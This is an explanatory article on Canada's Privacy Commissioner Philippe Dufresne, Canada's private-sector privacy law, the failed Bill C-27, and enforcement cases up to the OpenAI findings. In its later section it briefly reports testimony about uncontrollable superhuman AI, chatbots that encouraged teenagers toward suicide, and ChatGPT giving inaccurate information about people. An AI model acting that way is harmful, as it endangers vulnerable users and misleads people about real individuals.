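# Philippe Dufresne's calls for Canadian privacy law reform after Bill C-27 died in 2025

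## Canada's privacy law and the reform bill that died in January 2025

Philippe Dufresne has been Privacy Commissioner of Canada since 2022, on a seven-year term. He heads the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and, as an Agent of Parliament, reports to Parliament rather than to a minister. The OPC oversees the Privacy Act of 1983, which governs how federal institutions handle personal information, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which has governed the private sector since 2001. Dufresne wants Parliament to replace PIPEDA with a law that provides for binding orders, fines and rules relevant to artificial intelligence. Bill C-27, a government bill that would have done much of this, died in January 2025. Bill C-36 of June 2026 adopts much of what he asked for but gives the enforcement powers to another regulator.

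### How a PIPEDA case runs

A case starts with a complaint, which an individual may file in writing against an organization or the commissioner may open himself if he has reasonable grounds. Under the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), as consolidated by the Department of Justice Canada, he must then investigate, with a few exceptions, such as when another legal procedure would handle the complaint better. He has strong powers during the investigation and can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath, demand records and enter business premises.

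In fiscal year 2024–25, more than half of the complaints that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada closed under its two laws ended in early resolution, a form of mediation. The office closed 438 PIPEDA complaints that year, taking an average of 8.8 months for each. These figures come from its *Consolidated issue sheets for a general information session (ETHI)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for the House ethics committee.

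If the parties do not settle, the commissioner has a year after the complaint is filed to write a report with findings and recommendations. He may ask the organization to tell him by a set date what it has done about the recommendations or why it has done nothing. He cannot do more on his own, and because the recommendations are not binding, the organization may disagree and continue as before. Some provincial privacy commissioners and the federal Information Commissioner can issue binding orders.

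Forcing an organization to comply requires an application to the Federal Court. The complainant may apply within a year of the report. The commissioner may also apply, but needs the complainant's consent unless he opened the case himself. The judge can order the organization to correct its practices and publish a notice of what it is doing to correct them, and can award damages to the complainant. PIPEDA has no administrative monetary penalties, which are fines that a regulator or tribunal can impose without a criminal prosecution.

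The judge also considers the case afresh. Runa Angus, a senior official at the federal industry department, explained this to the House of Commons industry committee in May 2024 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #126 for Industry, Science and Technology*). The commissioner has no decision-making power, so the court owes his findings no deference, and he has to prove his case like any other litigant.

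This process can take years. The OPC received a complaint about Facebook on March 19, 2018, investigated it jointly with British Columbia's commissioner, and issued its report on April 25, 2019. In February 2020 it asked the Federal Court to declare that Facebook had broken the law and to order the company to comply, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Privacy Commissioner seeks Federal Court order against Facebook to enforce PIPEDA*. Facebook also challenged the investigation, and the Federal Court ruled on that challenge in *Facebook, Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* on April 13, 2023, five years after the complaint. By then Daniel Therrien, the commissioner who took Facebook to court, had left office. Litigation is also expensive for an office of this size. The OPC usually spends between $100,000 and $300,000 a year on outside counsel, but in 2023–24, with five cases before two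 levels of court, it spent about $771,000.

Most organizations seem to comply with the OPC's recommendations, even though the office has no power to make them binding. In a column for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a former OPC litigator recalls a strategy of taking every organization that ignored the recommendations to court. The litigator never had to appear before a judge, and credits the letters sent beforehand with the court application attached. Dufresne told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in October 2023 that two companies his office had found in breach, the coffee chain Tim Hortons and the retailer Home Depot, had followed its recommendations, but that this would not always happen. An organization that refuses can wait years for a ruling and owe no fine even if it loses.

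### What Bill C-27 would have changed

The government tabled Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022. It was the second attempt at reform, after a similar bill, C-11, died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. The new bill combined three separate acts.

The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. It would have let the commissioner make binding orders, after a formal proceeding called an inquiry, and recommend fines for listed violations. It would also have widened individuals' right to have their data deleted and treated minors' information as sensitive. Companies would have gained new grounds for using personal information without consent, including for a "legitimate interest" of the business.

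The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal between the commissioner and the courts. The tribunal would have decided whether to impose the fines that the commissioner recommended and heard appeals against his findings and orders.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Canada's first attempt at a law on AI systems. It would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm, but it left the term to be defined in later regulations. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 093* (2023), the Canadian Labour Congress objected to this, to the government's exemption from AIDA, and to placing the official who would supervise the act inside the ministry that promotes the AI industry. Therrien called AIDA "brief, even skeletal". He thought this was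 defensible for such a new technology, provided that the act itself recognized fundamental rights, including privacy.

### The recommendations of April 2023

Dufresne took office in the month the government tabled the bill and did not help draft it. In April 2023, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) sent his detailed response to the industry committee. The Office called the bill a step in the right direction and an improvement on both PIPEDA and Bill C-11, but asked for considerably more in 15 recommendations.

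Among other changes, Dufresne wanted the preamble to recognize privacy as a fundamental right in both languages. The English version referred to privacy "interests", while the French referred to a right. He wanted this right to prevail in the rare cases where it could not be reconciled with commercial aims. He also wanted the preamble to mention the best interests of the child. Companies, he recommended, should have to state specific and explicit purposes for collecting data, since the draft could have allowed vague ones such as "improving customer experience".

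Dufresne also recommended requiring companies to build privacy protections into products from the start, an approach called privacy by design. Before any high-risk project, they would have to write a privacy impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to personal information and how to reduce them. They would also have to explain automated decisions, predictions and profiles to anyone who asked. Dufresne sought to narrow several exceptions as well, including one for research, which the drafters had opened to commercial studies by dropping the word "scholarly".

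The rest were about procedure and drew on the office's own frustrations. Forty per cent of breach reports under PIPEDA reached it more than three months after the breach, so it asked for a seven-day limit. It wanted more freedom to settle cases through compliance agreements, in which an organization promises to correct its practices, and to register those agreements with a court. It also wanted to work more closely with other Canadian regulators. When it investigated the adult dating site Ashley Madison, it could share information with the Federal Trade Commission in the United States but not with Canada's own Competition Bureau.

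In a letter to the committee on October 3, 2023, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, appeared ready to accept four of Dufresne's fifteen recommendations: privacy as a fundamental right, the protection of children, compliance agreements and cooperation between regulators.

### Three gaps

Two weeks later Dufresne (2023), in *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, welcomed the letter and raised five points it had left out. Two were that the cabinet could create exceptions by regulation without showing they were necessary, and that the bill would require explanations only for automated decisions with a "significant impact". He gave more weight to the other three, which were impact assessments, fines and the tribunal. The tribunal became the main dispute over the bill.

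When a member asked which recommendation he would stress first, Dufresne chose impact assessments. AIDA would have made developers assess the risks of high-impact systems, but its definition of harm did not include privacy. A company building a system to screen job applicants or loan requests would have had to assess other harms, but not harm to the applicants' privacy. Dufresne thought this especially odd for generative AI, because G7 countries had ranked threats to privacy among its top three risks in an OECD report. He compared the assessments to a flight crew's pre-flight checks. He did not want them required for everything, and the 2023 submission had acknowledged that a universal requirement would burden small firms too heavily.

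The bill's list of violations that could lead to a fine left out section 12 of the CPPA, the "appropriate purposes" rule. Under that rule, a company may collect, use or disclose personal information only for purposes, and in a manner, that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The rule matters because it applies even with consent, including when people have clicked "accept" on something no reasonable person would approve. Quebec's law makes any violation liable to a fine. Dufresne said the omission was easy to correct, and it is hard to find a good reason for it in the hearings.

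The objection to the tribunal was that it would make cases longer and more expensive. A company that lost before the commissioner could have appealed to the tribunal, then asked the Federal Court for judicial review, then gone to the Federal Court of Appeal and, with permission, to the Supreme Court. The tribunal would have added a fourth layer of review to the three existing layers of courts. Dufresne offered the committee two ways to address this.

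| | Who can issue a binding order | Who can impose a fine | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA | Federal Court, after a fresh hearing | Nobody | Federal Court of Appeal, Supreme Court |
| Bill C-27 | Commissioner | Tribunal | Tribunal, Federal Court, Federal Court of Appeal, Supreme Court |
| Dufresne's option with a tribunal | Commissioner | Tribunal | Tribunal, Federal Court of Appeal, Supreme Court |
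| Dufresne's option without one | Commissioner | Commissioner | Federal Court, Federal Court of Appeal, Supreme Court |

### The dispute over the tribunal

The main argument for a separate body is that it would be fairer to companies accused of breaking the law. David Fraser, a lawyer who advises businesses on privacy, made this argument in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 091* (2023). He said the commissioner already advocates for privacy and educates the public about it, and under the new law might also become "the privacy police, the privacy judge and the privacy executioner". Fraser wanted the commissioner to act as prosecutor at most, with an independent body to decide whether a company had broken the law and what it should pay. Adam Kardash, another business lawyer, argued that companies need more procedural protection than PIPEDA's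 investigations give them, because fines for large corporations could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

Lawyers on the business side did not all agree. Fraser saw no reason why the Federal Court could not do the tribunal's job, and feared that setting up a tribunal would delay the law by years. Éloïse Gratton, who also advises large companies, worried that it would spoil the informal dialogue between firms and the OPC and add risk.

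The committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, asked Dufresne to play devil's advocate and give the best argument for the tribunal. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #90 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Dufresne gave much the same answer as Fraser, that too much authority would otherwise sit in one place. He agreed that a regulator that can issue orders and fines owes companies a fairer process than one that can only recommend. But he thought the bill already provided this through the inquiry. The commissioner would first investigate informally, and the case would then move to a formal stage, where the parties could be heard, before any order or fine. He said that regulators in Quebec, France and Britain work this way, and that the Supreme Court has accepted that one administrative body may hold several roles if it manages them properly. In most of the European Union, the privacy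 regulator also issues the fines and the courts review them. Therrien agreed with his successor and knew of no other jurisdiction with a tribunal like the one in the bill.

Dufresne's reply answers part of the objection, because an inquiry gives the company a hearing. But the office that investigated the company still decides the case, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks, as Fraser does, that the judge must come from outside. Fraser's argument does not show that a new tribunal is needed either, because a court could be the outside judge.

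Government officials made a further argument for the tribunal in May 2024. It would have had to accept the commissioner's findings of fact unless there was a compelling reason not to, whereas the Federal Court now hears everything afresh. Samir Chhabra, a director general at the industry department, said this would give companies more reason to settle. He said that over 20 years the commissioner had lost 70 per cent of the court cases in which the office was the main appellant. He did not say how many cases that was, and he counted overturned recommendations for fines among the losses, although PIPEDA has no such fines.

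The comparison has a larger weakness. By Angus's own account, the court starts afresh because the commissioner has no power to decide. Both of Dufresne's options would have given him that power, so how judges treat him under PIPEDA is weak evidence of how they would treat him under either option. Chhabra also told members that nobody could appeal the tribunal's decisions. Strictly speaking, that was true, but the losing party could still have sought judicial review in the Federal Court, as the OPC had pointed out a year earlier.

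### Prorogation

The bill had passed second reading in April 2023, and the industry committee began reviewing it clause by clause a year later. Debate over the tribunal then delayed it. In May 2024, members were debating an amendment, CPC-9, that would have removed the tribunal from the bill, and Chhabra warned them at a hearing that the amendment would affect provisions throughout the CPPA (openparliament.ca). Opposition parties feared that the tribunal would slow enforcement and weaken the OPC, according to the law firm Gowling WLG (2025). Members also discussed splitting off AIDA so that the privacy rules could go ahead without it, but reached no agreement.

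Bill C-27 was still at clause-by-clause study on January 6, 2025, when the Governor General accepted Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request to prorogue Parliament until March 24. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and kills every government bill that has not passed. The law firm Blakes (2025) explained that such a bill can become law only if it is reintroduced and goes through all three readings in both the House of Commons and the Senate.

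## January to October 2025: the case put to a new government

Dufresne had prepared for the possibility that Bill C-27 would fail. He was the chief lawyer of the House of Commons before he became commissioner, and he knew that bills often die. Kris Klein, who runs the IAPP's work in Canada, wrote in a January 2025 IAPP column that Dufresne had set his priorities knowing that a new law might not pass during his term. Dufresne had promised to use every tool he had, with or without new laws.

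### Making do with the existing laws

Dufresne responded formally to the loss of the bill in *Prioritizing privacy in a data-driven world* (2025), the 2024–25 annual report of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. He wrote that until Parliament changed the privacy laws, the existing ones applied to new technologies such as generative AI, and he would enforce them. He was already investigating OpenAI with three provincial commissioners, and in February 2025 he opened an investigation into how X Corp. uses personal information to develop AI.

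He had also begun to reorganize the office under what he calls the transformation plan. He announced it in January 2025, but it came out of an internal review that started the previous fall, when the bill was still before the industry committee, so it was not simply a reaction to prorogation. Tight budgets were another reason.

The plan puts the OPC staff who work informally with organizations and the staff who investigate them into one sector. Dufresne describes their work as a continuum from public statements and guidance, through advice and compliance agreements, to full investigations. He wants to settle most problems early and keep in-depth investigations for the most important ones. In *Keynote Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2025), a speech to the IAPP's Canadian symposium on May 12, he said "ethical walls" would still separate the lines of work, so that a company could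 ask for advice in confidence without triggering an investigation. People who agree with David Fraser that the commissioner plays too many roles may not think the walls are enough.

In one early example, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) contacted LinkedIn instead of opening a formal investigation, after media reported that the company had started training AI models on its members' personal information without first notifying them. LinkedIn paused the practice for Canadian members. According to the OPC's next annual report, *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026), LinkedIn resumed it in November 2025 after promising members advance notice and a way to opt out, and agreeing to limit the personal information in its training data. This was faster than a court case, but it worked because LinkedIn was willing to cooperate.

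The plan's effect on the office's overall speed is harder to judge. Dufresne told the symposium that the share of investigations more than a year old had fallen from 24 per cent to 9 per cent in two years. Much of that fall must have come before the plan, which was only a few months old when the fiscal year ended in March 2025. Complaints to the OPC under PIPEDA then more than doubled, from 1,458 in 2024–25 to 3,044 in 2025–26, and new files took an average of 66 days to process, against a standard of 28. The office does not know why complaints rose but suspects that AI-enhanced search engines have made it easier for people to find out how to complain.

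### The approach to the Carney government

Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025 and won an election in April. Dufresne gave his symposium speech two weeks after the vote. He said he was confident that reform would again become a priority in the new Parliament, and he asked for the power to issue orders and "monetary consequences in appropriate cases".

He tied this request to Prime Minister Carney's plans to transform the economy, partly through AI. Dufresne argued that Canadians would fully embrace AI only if they trusted companies to develop and use it responsibly. He cited survey results showing that only 40 per cent of Canadians believed businesses respect their privacy rights, compared with 62 per cent for the government, and that 41 per cent had stopped dealing with a company after a privacy breach. These figures show that people distrust companies with their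 data, but his argument also depends on people using AI more if the commissioner could fine those companies, and they are not evidence of that.

Dufresne repeated the appeal in his annual report, which he submitted to Parliament on June 5. He asked the 45th Parliament to reform the Privacy Act as well as the private-sector law. He wanted both to recognize privacy as a fundamental right. He also wrote that modern laws should support a strong economy and allow trade with Canada's international partners to flourish. He had made this economic argument before, but it suited a government that had put the economy first.

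Dufresne seems to have made this case mostly in public. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists three submissions to the government in 2025–26, and none is a letter to Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as minister for AI in May 2025. Two were responses to consultations by the industry department, one on certifying companies that send data across borders and one on a new AI strategy. In the third, the Office asked the culture minister to restore a privacy clause that Parliament had accidentally deleted from the Broadcasting Act. Dufresne may also have raised reform with ministers in private.

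### 23andMe: one investigation, two outcomes

On June 17, 2025, twelve days after the annual report, Dufresne and John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner, presented the results of a joint investigation into 23andMe, which sells genetic tests directly to consumers. The case was a good illustration of the powers Dufresne lacked.

In 2023 a hacker broke into 23andMe's systems by credential stuffing, trying usernames and passwords stolen from other websites until some worked. The breach affected almost 7 million people, including nearly 320,000 in Canada. It exposed information about their health, ethnicity and relatives, much of it derived from their DNA, and someone later offered the data for sale online. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada following an investigation* (2025), Dufresne said 23andMe had lacked basic protections, including multi-factor authentication, strong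 password requirements, checks for leaked passwords, and adequate monitoring for unusual activity.

Edwards fined the company £2.31 million, or C$4.24 million (CP24, 2025), but Dufresne had no power to fine it. The two regulators had investigated the breach together and presented their findings side by side, so the difference came from the laws they enforce rather than the evidence.

The difference also affected what each commissioner could do next. 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy in March, and a non-profit founded by its former chief executive had just agreed to buy it for US$305 million. Edwards warned the new owners of further penalties if they did not fix the problems. *Give me more power, privacy commissioner says after toothless 23andMe investigation* (Osman, 2025) reports that Dufresne could only say he would go to court if necessary. He told reporters that privacy authorities around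 the world had the power to fine and that he hoped and expected the new Parliament to give it to him. Carney's cabinet had not yet indicated whether it would revive the bill.

The 23andMe case shows that the UK regulator could fine the company and the Canadian one could not, but it is weaker evidence that fines prevent breaches. The UK regulator already had the power to fine when the breach happened, and 23andMe still did not protect its customers properly. The fine was also small, at roughly one per cent of the price the non-profit had agreed to pay. Any deterrent effect would have to come from larger fines or from other companies taking notice.

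Companies in Canada had some reason to take notice, because Quebec's private-sector privacy law allows substantial penalties. A law firm noted this in a commentary on Mondaq and said that privacy professionals expected the federal government to introduce penalties too.

### Aylo: waiting for a court

The case against Aylo, which operates Pornhub, shows what happens when a company refuses the OPC's recommendations. It began with a complaint from a woman whose former boyfriend had uploaded an intimate video of her without her consent. Aylo, then called MindGeek, asked only the uploader to attest that everyone in a video had agreed to its publication. To have a video removed, a person had to send a separate request for every copy on every website.

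Dufresne published his findings in February 2024. He concluded that Aylo could not rely on the uploader's word and had to obtain consent directly from each person shown. The company changed some of its practices during and after the investigation but did not accept his recommendations. In February 2025 he applied to the Federal Court for an order requiring Aylo to adopt specific measures to ensure that everyone in an intimate video has consented. He announced the application on March 3 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner seeks Federal Court order requiring Pornhub operator to comply*, 2025).

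In October 2025, the court allowed two outside groups to join the case: CIPPIC (2025), a public-interest law clinic, and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF). LEAF argues that the court should consider how much more the non-consensual sharing of intimate images harms women, girls, and trans and non-binary people. In June 2026, 16 months after Dufresne applied, the court had still not set a hearing date, according to LEAF's case summary, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Aylo (2025)*.

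Dufresne has repeatedly cited the case to argue for binding orders. At the 23andMe news conference, he said that the power to issue them "would make it immediate". In February 2026, he told the House ethics committee that going to court took time and a lot of resources, and that Canadians had no protection from the practice in the meantime (openparliament.ca).

"Immediate" is probably too strong. Bill C-27 would have required a formal inquiry before an order, and Aylo has so much at stake that it would probably challenge the order and ask a court to suspend it. But Aylo can now carry on while it waits for a hearing, whereas a binding order would require it to change its practices unless a court suspended the order. For people who appear in these videos without their consent, that difference matters more than how long the litigation lasts.

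### The seven priorities of October 2025

On October 2, 2025, Dufresne appeared before the Senate legal affairs committee to discuss Bill S-209, which would restrict young people's access to online pornography. A senator also asked for more about his views on privacy reform. He replied on October 14 with his full program, a list of seven priorities for PIPEDA, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Letter to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs* (2025).

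The list is shorter than the 15 recommendations he made in 2023. It leaves out some earlier requests, including the one for companies to explain automated decisions to anyone who asks. But he now had to ask for the power to issue binding orders. Bill C-27 would have given him that power, so in 2023 he could concentrate on improving the bill's details.

#### Orders, fines and audits

Dufresne's first request was for the power to issue binding orders, impose administrative monetary penalties and carry out proactive audits. He had needed the power to order Aylo to change its practices, and to fine 23andMe for what it had already done, since no order could recover the stolen data.

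In the letter, Dufresne asked to impose fines himself, which was more than he had been ready to accept in 2023, when one of his two options left fines to a tribunal. He did not specify in the letter how large the fines should be or who should hear appeals. Nor did he return to Fraser's objection, which a government drafting a new bill would have to answer.

The audits would let him check how a company handles personal information before anything goes wrong. Under PIPEDA he can audit a company only if he has reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the law. The case of Staples, the office supplies retailer, shows why a wider power might help. After the OPC audited it in 2011, Staples promised to improve how it wiped data from returned devices. In January 2026 an investigation found that it was still reselling laptops with customers' information on them. Routine audits might have caught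 this years earlier. But audits take staff, and the OPC may not have many to spare now that it receives twice as many complaints.

Dufresne would probably not need to issue orders or fines very often. In investigations that the OPC closed in 2025–26, TikTok, the grocery chain Loblaw, Staples and Bell Canada all agreed to make changes. He told the IAPP symposium that the power to issue orders would help even in such cases, because it would resolve them faster and encourage companies to take privacy seriously from the start. This is plausible, since a company has less to gain from delay if it expects an order at the end, but he gave no figures from the provinces whose commissioners already have that power, which would have been the obvious test. Without it, he has to count on companies to cooperate, as he told a member of Parliament who asked in February 2026 what would happen if a company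 missed a deadline (openparliament.ca).

#### The other six

Dufresne's second priority was to recognize privacy as a fundamental right. PIPEDA's purpose clause mentions a right of privacy but sets it beside organizations' need to use personal information, and does not call it fundamental. Dufresne wanted the recognition in the purpose clause and in a preamble within the act. It would guide judges and the commissioner in interpreting the existing rules, for instance when deciding whether a company's purpose for using personal information is appropriate, without creating a new rule for companies.

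PIPEDA has no special protections for children either. Dufresne asked Parliament to write the best interests of the child into the law, so that companies would have to treat young people's rights and well-being as a primary consideration. He also wanted the law to require him to develop a code of practice explaining what this means. A month earlier, he and three provincial commissioners had found that TikTok collected personal information from the hundreds of thousands of Canadian children who used it each year, even though its terms exclude anyone under 13. He went ahead with a code under the existing law and released it on October 20, 2026. But as the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) pointed out, the code is guidance on how the OPC interprets PIPEDA and imposes no new legal obligations.

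Dufresne's fourth priority, a framework for de-identified and anonymized data, would also help businesses. De-identified data is data from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers, while anonymized data is data that nobody should be able to trace back to a person. PIPEDA does not set out separate rules for each, so companies have to work out for themselves how much they must remove before they can keep or reuse the data. Loblaw, for example, kept the purchase histories of people who had deleted their loyalty accounts. It removed details such as names and email addresses, but the OPC found that this did not do enough to prevent someone from identifying them. Loblaw agreed to an independent review of its method, but with clear standards it would have known in advance what to do.

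Dufresne also wanted an explicit right to have personal information deleted or de-listed. A de-listed page stays online, but the search engine no longer shows it in results for the person's name. PIPEDA lets people withdraw their consent, within limits, but does not mention de-listing. In August 2025, after investigating a complaint about Google, Dufresne found that a right to de-listing already exists in limited circumstances, when the risk of serious harm to the person outweighs the public interest in finding the information. Prosecutors had soon dropped a criminal charge against the complainant, but Google searches for the person's name still brought up news articles about it years later. The complainant reported a physical assault, lost job opportunities and severe stigma as a result. A year after the findings, Dufresne had to ask the Federal Court to order Google to follow his recommendations,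 according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026). Explicit wording would settle whether the right exists, but without the power to make binding orders, he would still need the court to enforce it.

The sixth priority repeated two requests from 2023, privacy by design and privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities, neither of which PIPEDA requires. Both seem needed, since in 2024 the OPC and 25 other privacy authorities examined more than 1,000 websites and apps and found that 97 per cent used at least one deceptive design, such as making it easier to accept advertising cookies than to refuse them. The OPC then wrote to 27 organizations, and nearly three quarters promised improvements, but it could not compel the others to act.

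The last item on Dufresne's list was specific rules for personal information that leaves the country, which he presented as a way to promote international trade. Under PIPEDA, a company remains responsible for data it sends abroad for processing, but the law does not require it to assess how well the other country protects that data. This was the vaguest item on the list because Dufresne did not say what the rules should be.

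#### The Privacy Act and a second letter

The letter also listed seven priorities for the Privacy Act. Federal institutions would be legally required to collect only necessary and proportionate information, assess high-risk programs in advance, safeguard the information they hold, and report breaches. The commissioner would be able to issue binding orders, publish findings more freely, and decline or discontinue complaints. Dufresne did not ask for the power to fine federal institutions.

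During a hearing on the OPC's budget in May 2026, members of the House ethics committee asked Dufresne for details of his recommendations. On May 14 he sent them both lists in the *Letter to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). The items were the same as in his letter to the Senate seven months earlier.

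## October 2025 to June 2026: privacy law as the basis of AI regulation

AIDA, the AI act in Bill C-27, died with the bill. By the fall of 2025 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, planned to bring parts of the bill back as a new privacy law. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*, Dufresne (2026) told the House ethics committee on February 2 that privacy legislation should be "at the heart of AI regulation" because personal information is "at the heart of artificial intelligence". Companies use personal information to train and run AI systems, so a law that governs the information also governs much of what the systems do.

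Dufresne had already made the case to Minister Solomon in writing. In October 2025 the government held a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy, and he responded on October 31 with a submission and a covering letter to Solomon. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada consultation* (2025), he singled out two of his 15 recommendations on Bill C-27 as especially important for AI. These were to recognize privacy as a fundamental right and to require privacy by design, along with privacy impact assessments for high-risk projects. He repeated both to the committee in February, and added that companies should be open about using AI and accountable for its decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan or a job.

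### A bank that screens job applicants

Suppose a bank buys an AI system that reads résumés, scores recorded video interviews and rejects the lowest-ranked applicants before a recruiter sees them. Recognizing privacy as a fundamental right would matter if an applicant complained that the system judged people's temperament from their facial expressions, though it would not give the bank any new task. The commissioner, and perhaps later a judge, would have to decide whether a reasonable person would consider judging temperament this way appropriate, and the bank would probably need a better reason than saving recruiters' time.

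Privacy by design would apply when the bank chose the system and set it up. The bank might leave out the video, collect only information relevant to the job, and delete rejected applicants' files after a fixed period. For the impact assessment, it would have to write down, before anyone applied, what information the system takes in, where the supplier stores it, what happens when a score is wrong, and how the bank will reduce these risks. Dufresne also wants developers to consider the effects on groups that have historically faced discrimination, so the bank should check whether the system gives some of them lower scores.

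Transparency and accountability would help people the bank had already turned down. The bank would have to tell applicants that it uses AI, and it could not blame the supplier for a bad decision. Dufresne (2026) said in *Building trust*, a March speech in Victoria, that companies should be able to explain on request every prediction, recommendation, decision and profile that an automated system produces. An applicant could then ask the bank to explain the score as well as the rejection.

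It is less clear that he wanted Parliament to require explanations by law. Explanations were not among the AI amendments he listed in February and March, nor among his seven priorities. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal member who has long worked with AI, pointed out at the February hearing that explanations are hard to provide. Neural networks give a result without showing how they reached it. Dufresne replied that he had recommended more transparency and a human role in decisions (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence Number 025*, 2026). He agreed that the law had to change to deal with companies that say they do not know how their own systems decide, but he did not say what the change should be. The bank could tell an applicant what information the system used, but perhaps not why it gave a low score.

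PIPEDA protects job applicants only at federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines, so the employer in this example has to be one of those. Employment is mostly a provincial matter. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own private-sector privacy laws, but a retailer in Ontario could use the same system and have no obligations to its applicants under PIPEDA. None of Dufresne's seven priorities would change that, although hiring is one of his two standard examples.

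### The harms that privacy law misses

Privacy law can apply to an AI harm when it involves information about an identifiable person. That covers many harms, including training on people's data without consent, deepfakes, unfair profiling, leaks, and false statements about someone. But most of the other witnesses on February 2 had come to discuss other issues.

In the hour before Dufresne spoke, David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, told members that companies were trying to build AI far more capable than people without knowing how to control it, and that this could end in human extinction. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, wanted Canada to prohibit such "superintelligence" until developers could show that it was safe and the public agreed to it. His colleague Max Tegmark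 said that Canada regulated AI less than sandwiches. He wanted companies to prove that AI products were safe before selling them, as drug companies must.

Very little of this depends on personal information. A model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid without processing any Canadian's data, and an assessment limited to privacy would not cover either danger. Nor would it cover unemployment. When Luc Thériault, the Bloc Québécois member who had proposed the study, asked about white-collar workers who lose their jobs to AI, Dufresne answered that protecting jobs was slightly outside his mandate. His conclusion is therefore broader than his argument supports. Many AI systems rely heavily on personal information, but privacy law is central only to the harms that arise from using that information.

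Privacy law can only partly address chatbots that encourage people to harm themselves. Several witnesses mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Privacy law can limit what a company collects about a teenager and how it uses that information, but the harm comes mainly from what the chatbot says. The government tabled a separate bill on June 10, 2026, to address this problem. Dufresne welcomed the bill, which covers social media and AI chatbots.

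Other testimony supports starting with Canada's existing laws. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, considered smarter-than-human AI the biggest threat to Canadians' safety and thought that only international action could deal with it. But in the same committee's *Evidence Number 024* (2026), he said that existing laws could protect Canadians much better if regulators had more resources, and that this might work faster than other measures. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer at Gowling WLG who testified as an individual, said he could not define superintelligence and would rather Parliament look first at the riskier uses of today's AI, in fields such as biometrics, employment and justice. Privacy law covers many of those uses, so it is a sensible place to begin, even though it cannot regulate AI on its own.

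### Innovation and trust

Guilmain was much less sympathetic to new obligations. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence Number 019* (2025), he warned that "heavier doesn't mean better". He said Quebec now tends to put impact assessments into almost any legislation and that most organizations cannot manage them. He gave the example of a CrossFit gym owner in a small Quebec municipality who wants to use AI to give members feedback on their movements. Under the European Union's AI Act, he said, the owner would first need compliance assessments, written policies and human oversight, and possibly a register of incidents. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, likewise asked Canada in its comments on the AI strategy not to put "unnecessary barriers" in the way of deploying AI.

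Dufresne replies with the argument he made in May 2025, that people adopt technology they trust. In his submission he quoted Solomon's remark that "adoption moves at the speed of trust". He also cited an OPC survey in which 83 per cent of Canadians were at least somewhat concerned about their privacy when using AI tools, and 88 per cent had some concern about their information being used to train AI. In Victoria he added a survey by the accounting firm PwC Canada, in which 61 per cent of businesses said unclear or changing legal requirements were a major challenge in adopting AI.

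These figures are weaker support than he suggests. People seem to be using AI even though they worry about it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported in June 2026 that 57 per cent of Canadians had tried AI tools, up from 25 per cent in 2023, and that the share of businesses using AI had risen from 6 to 16 per cent in two years. Both increases happened under PIPEDA, without a stronger law, though distrust may still hold back more sensitive uses, such as in health care. The PwC survey shows that businesses want clear rules, but clear rules can also be lenient.

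Dufresne would require impact assessments only for high-risk activities, so the gym might not need one, depending on how Parliament defined high risk. He also liked a provision in Bill C-27 that would have let him approve codes of practice. A small company that followed an approved code could cite it in response to a complaint, and would be less likely to face an investigation or a fine. His submission also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator helps companies test new products under controlled conditions.

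Dufresne accepted that companies could develop AI internally without people's consent if they had proportionate safeguards. This is a considerable concession, because many of his survey respondents worried about their information being used to train AI. Such a law might gain industry support more easily than public trust.

### ChatGPT and Grok

Dufresne told the ethics committee in February that he expected his investigations of OpenAI and of X's chatbot, Grok, to inform policy on AI. By mid-June he had published findings on both, and he used each to argue for a new law.

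The OpenAI investigation began in April 2023 and examined how the company had obtained training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI innovation meets privacy regulation*. On May 6, 2026, Dufresne and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta announced that OpenAI had collected data too broadly, including sensitive personal information. ChatGPT also gave inaccurate information about people, who could not see, correct or delete what the company held on them. OpenAI agreed to significantly limit the personal information it uses to train new models, and Dufresne declared the complaint "well founded and conditionally resolved".

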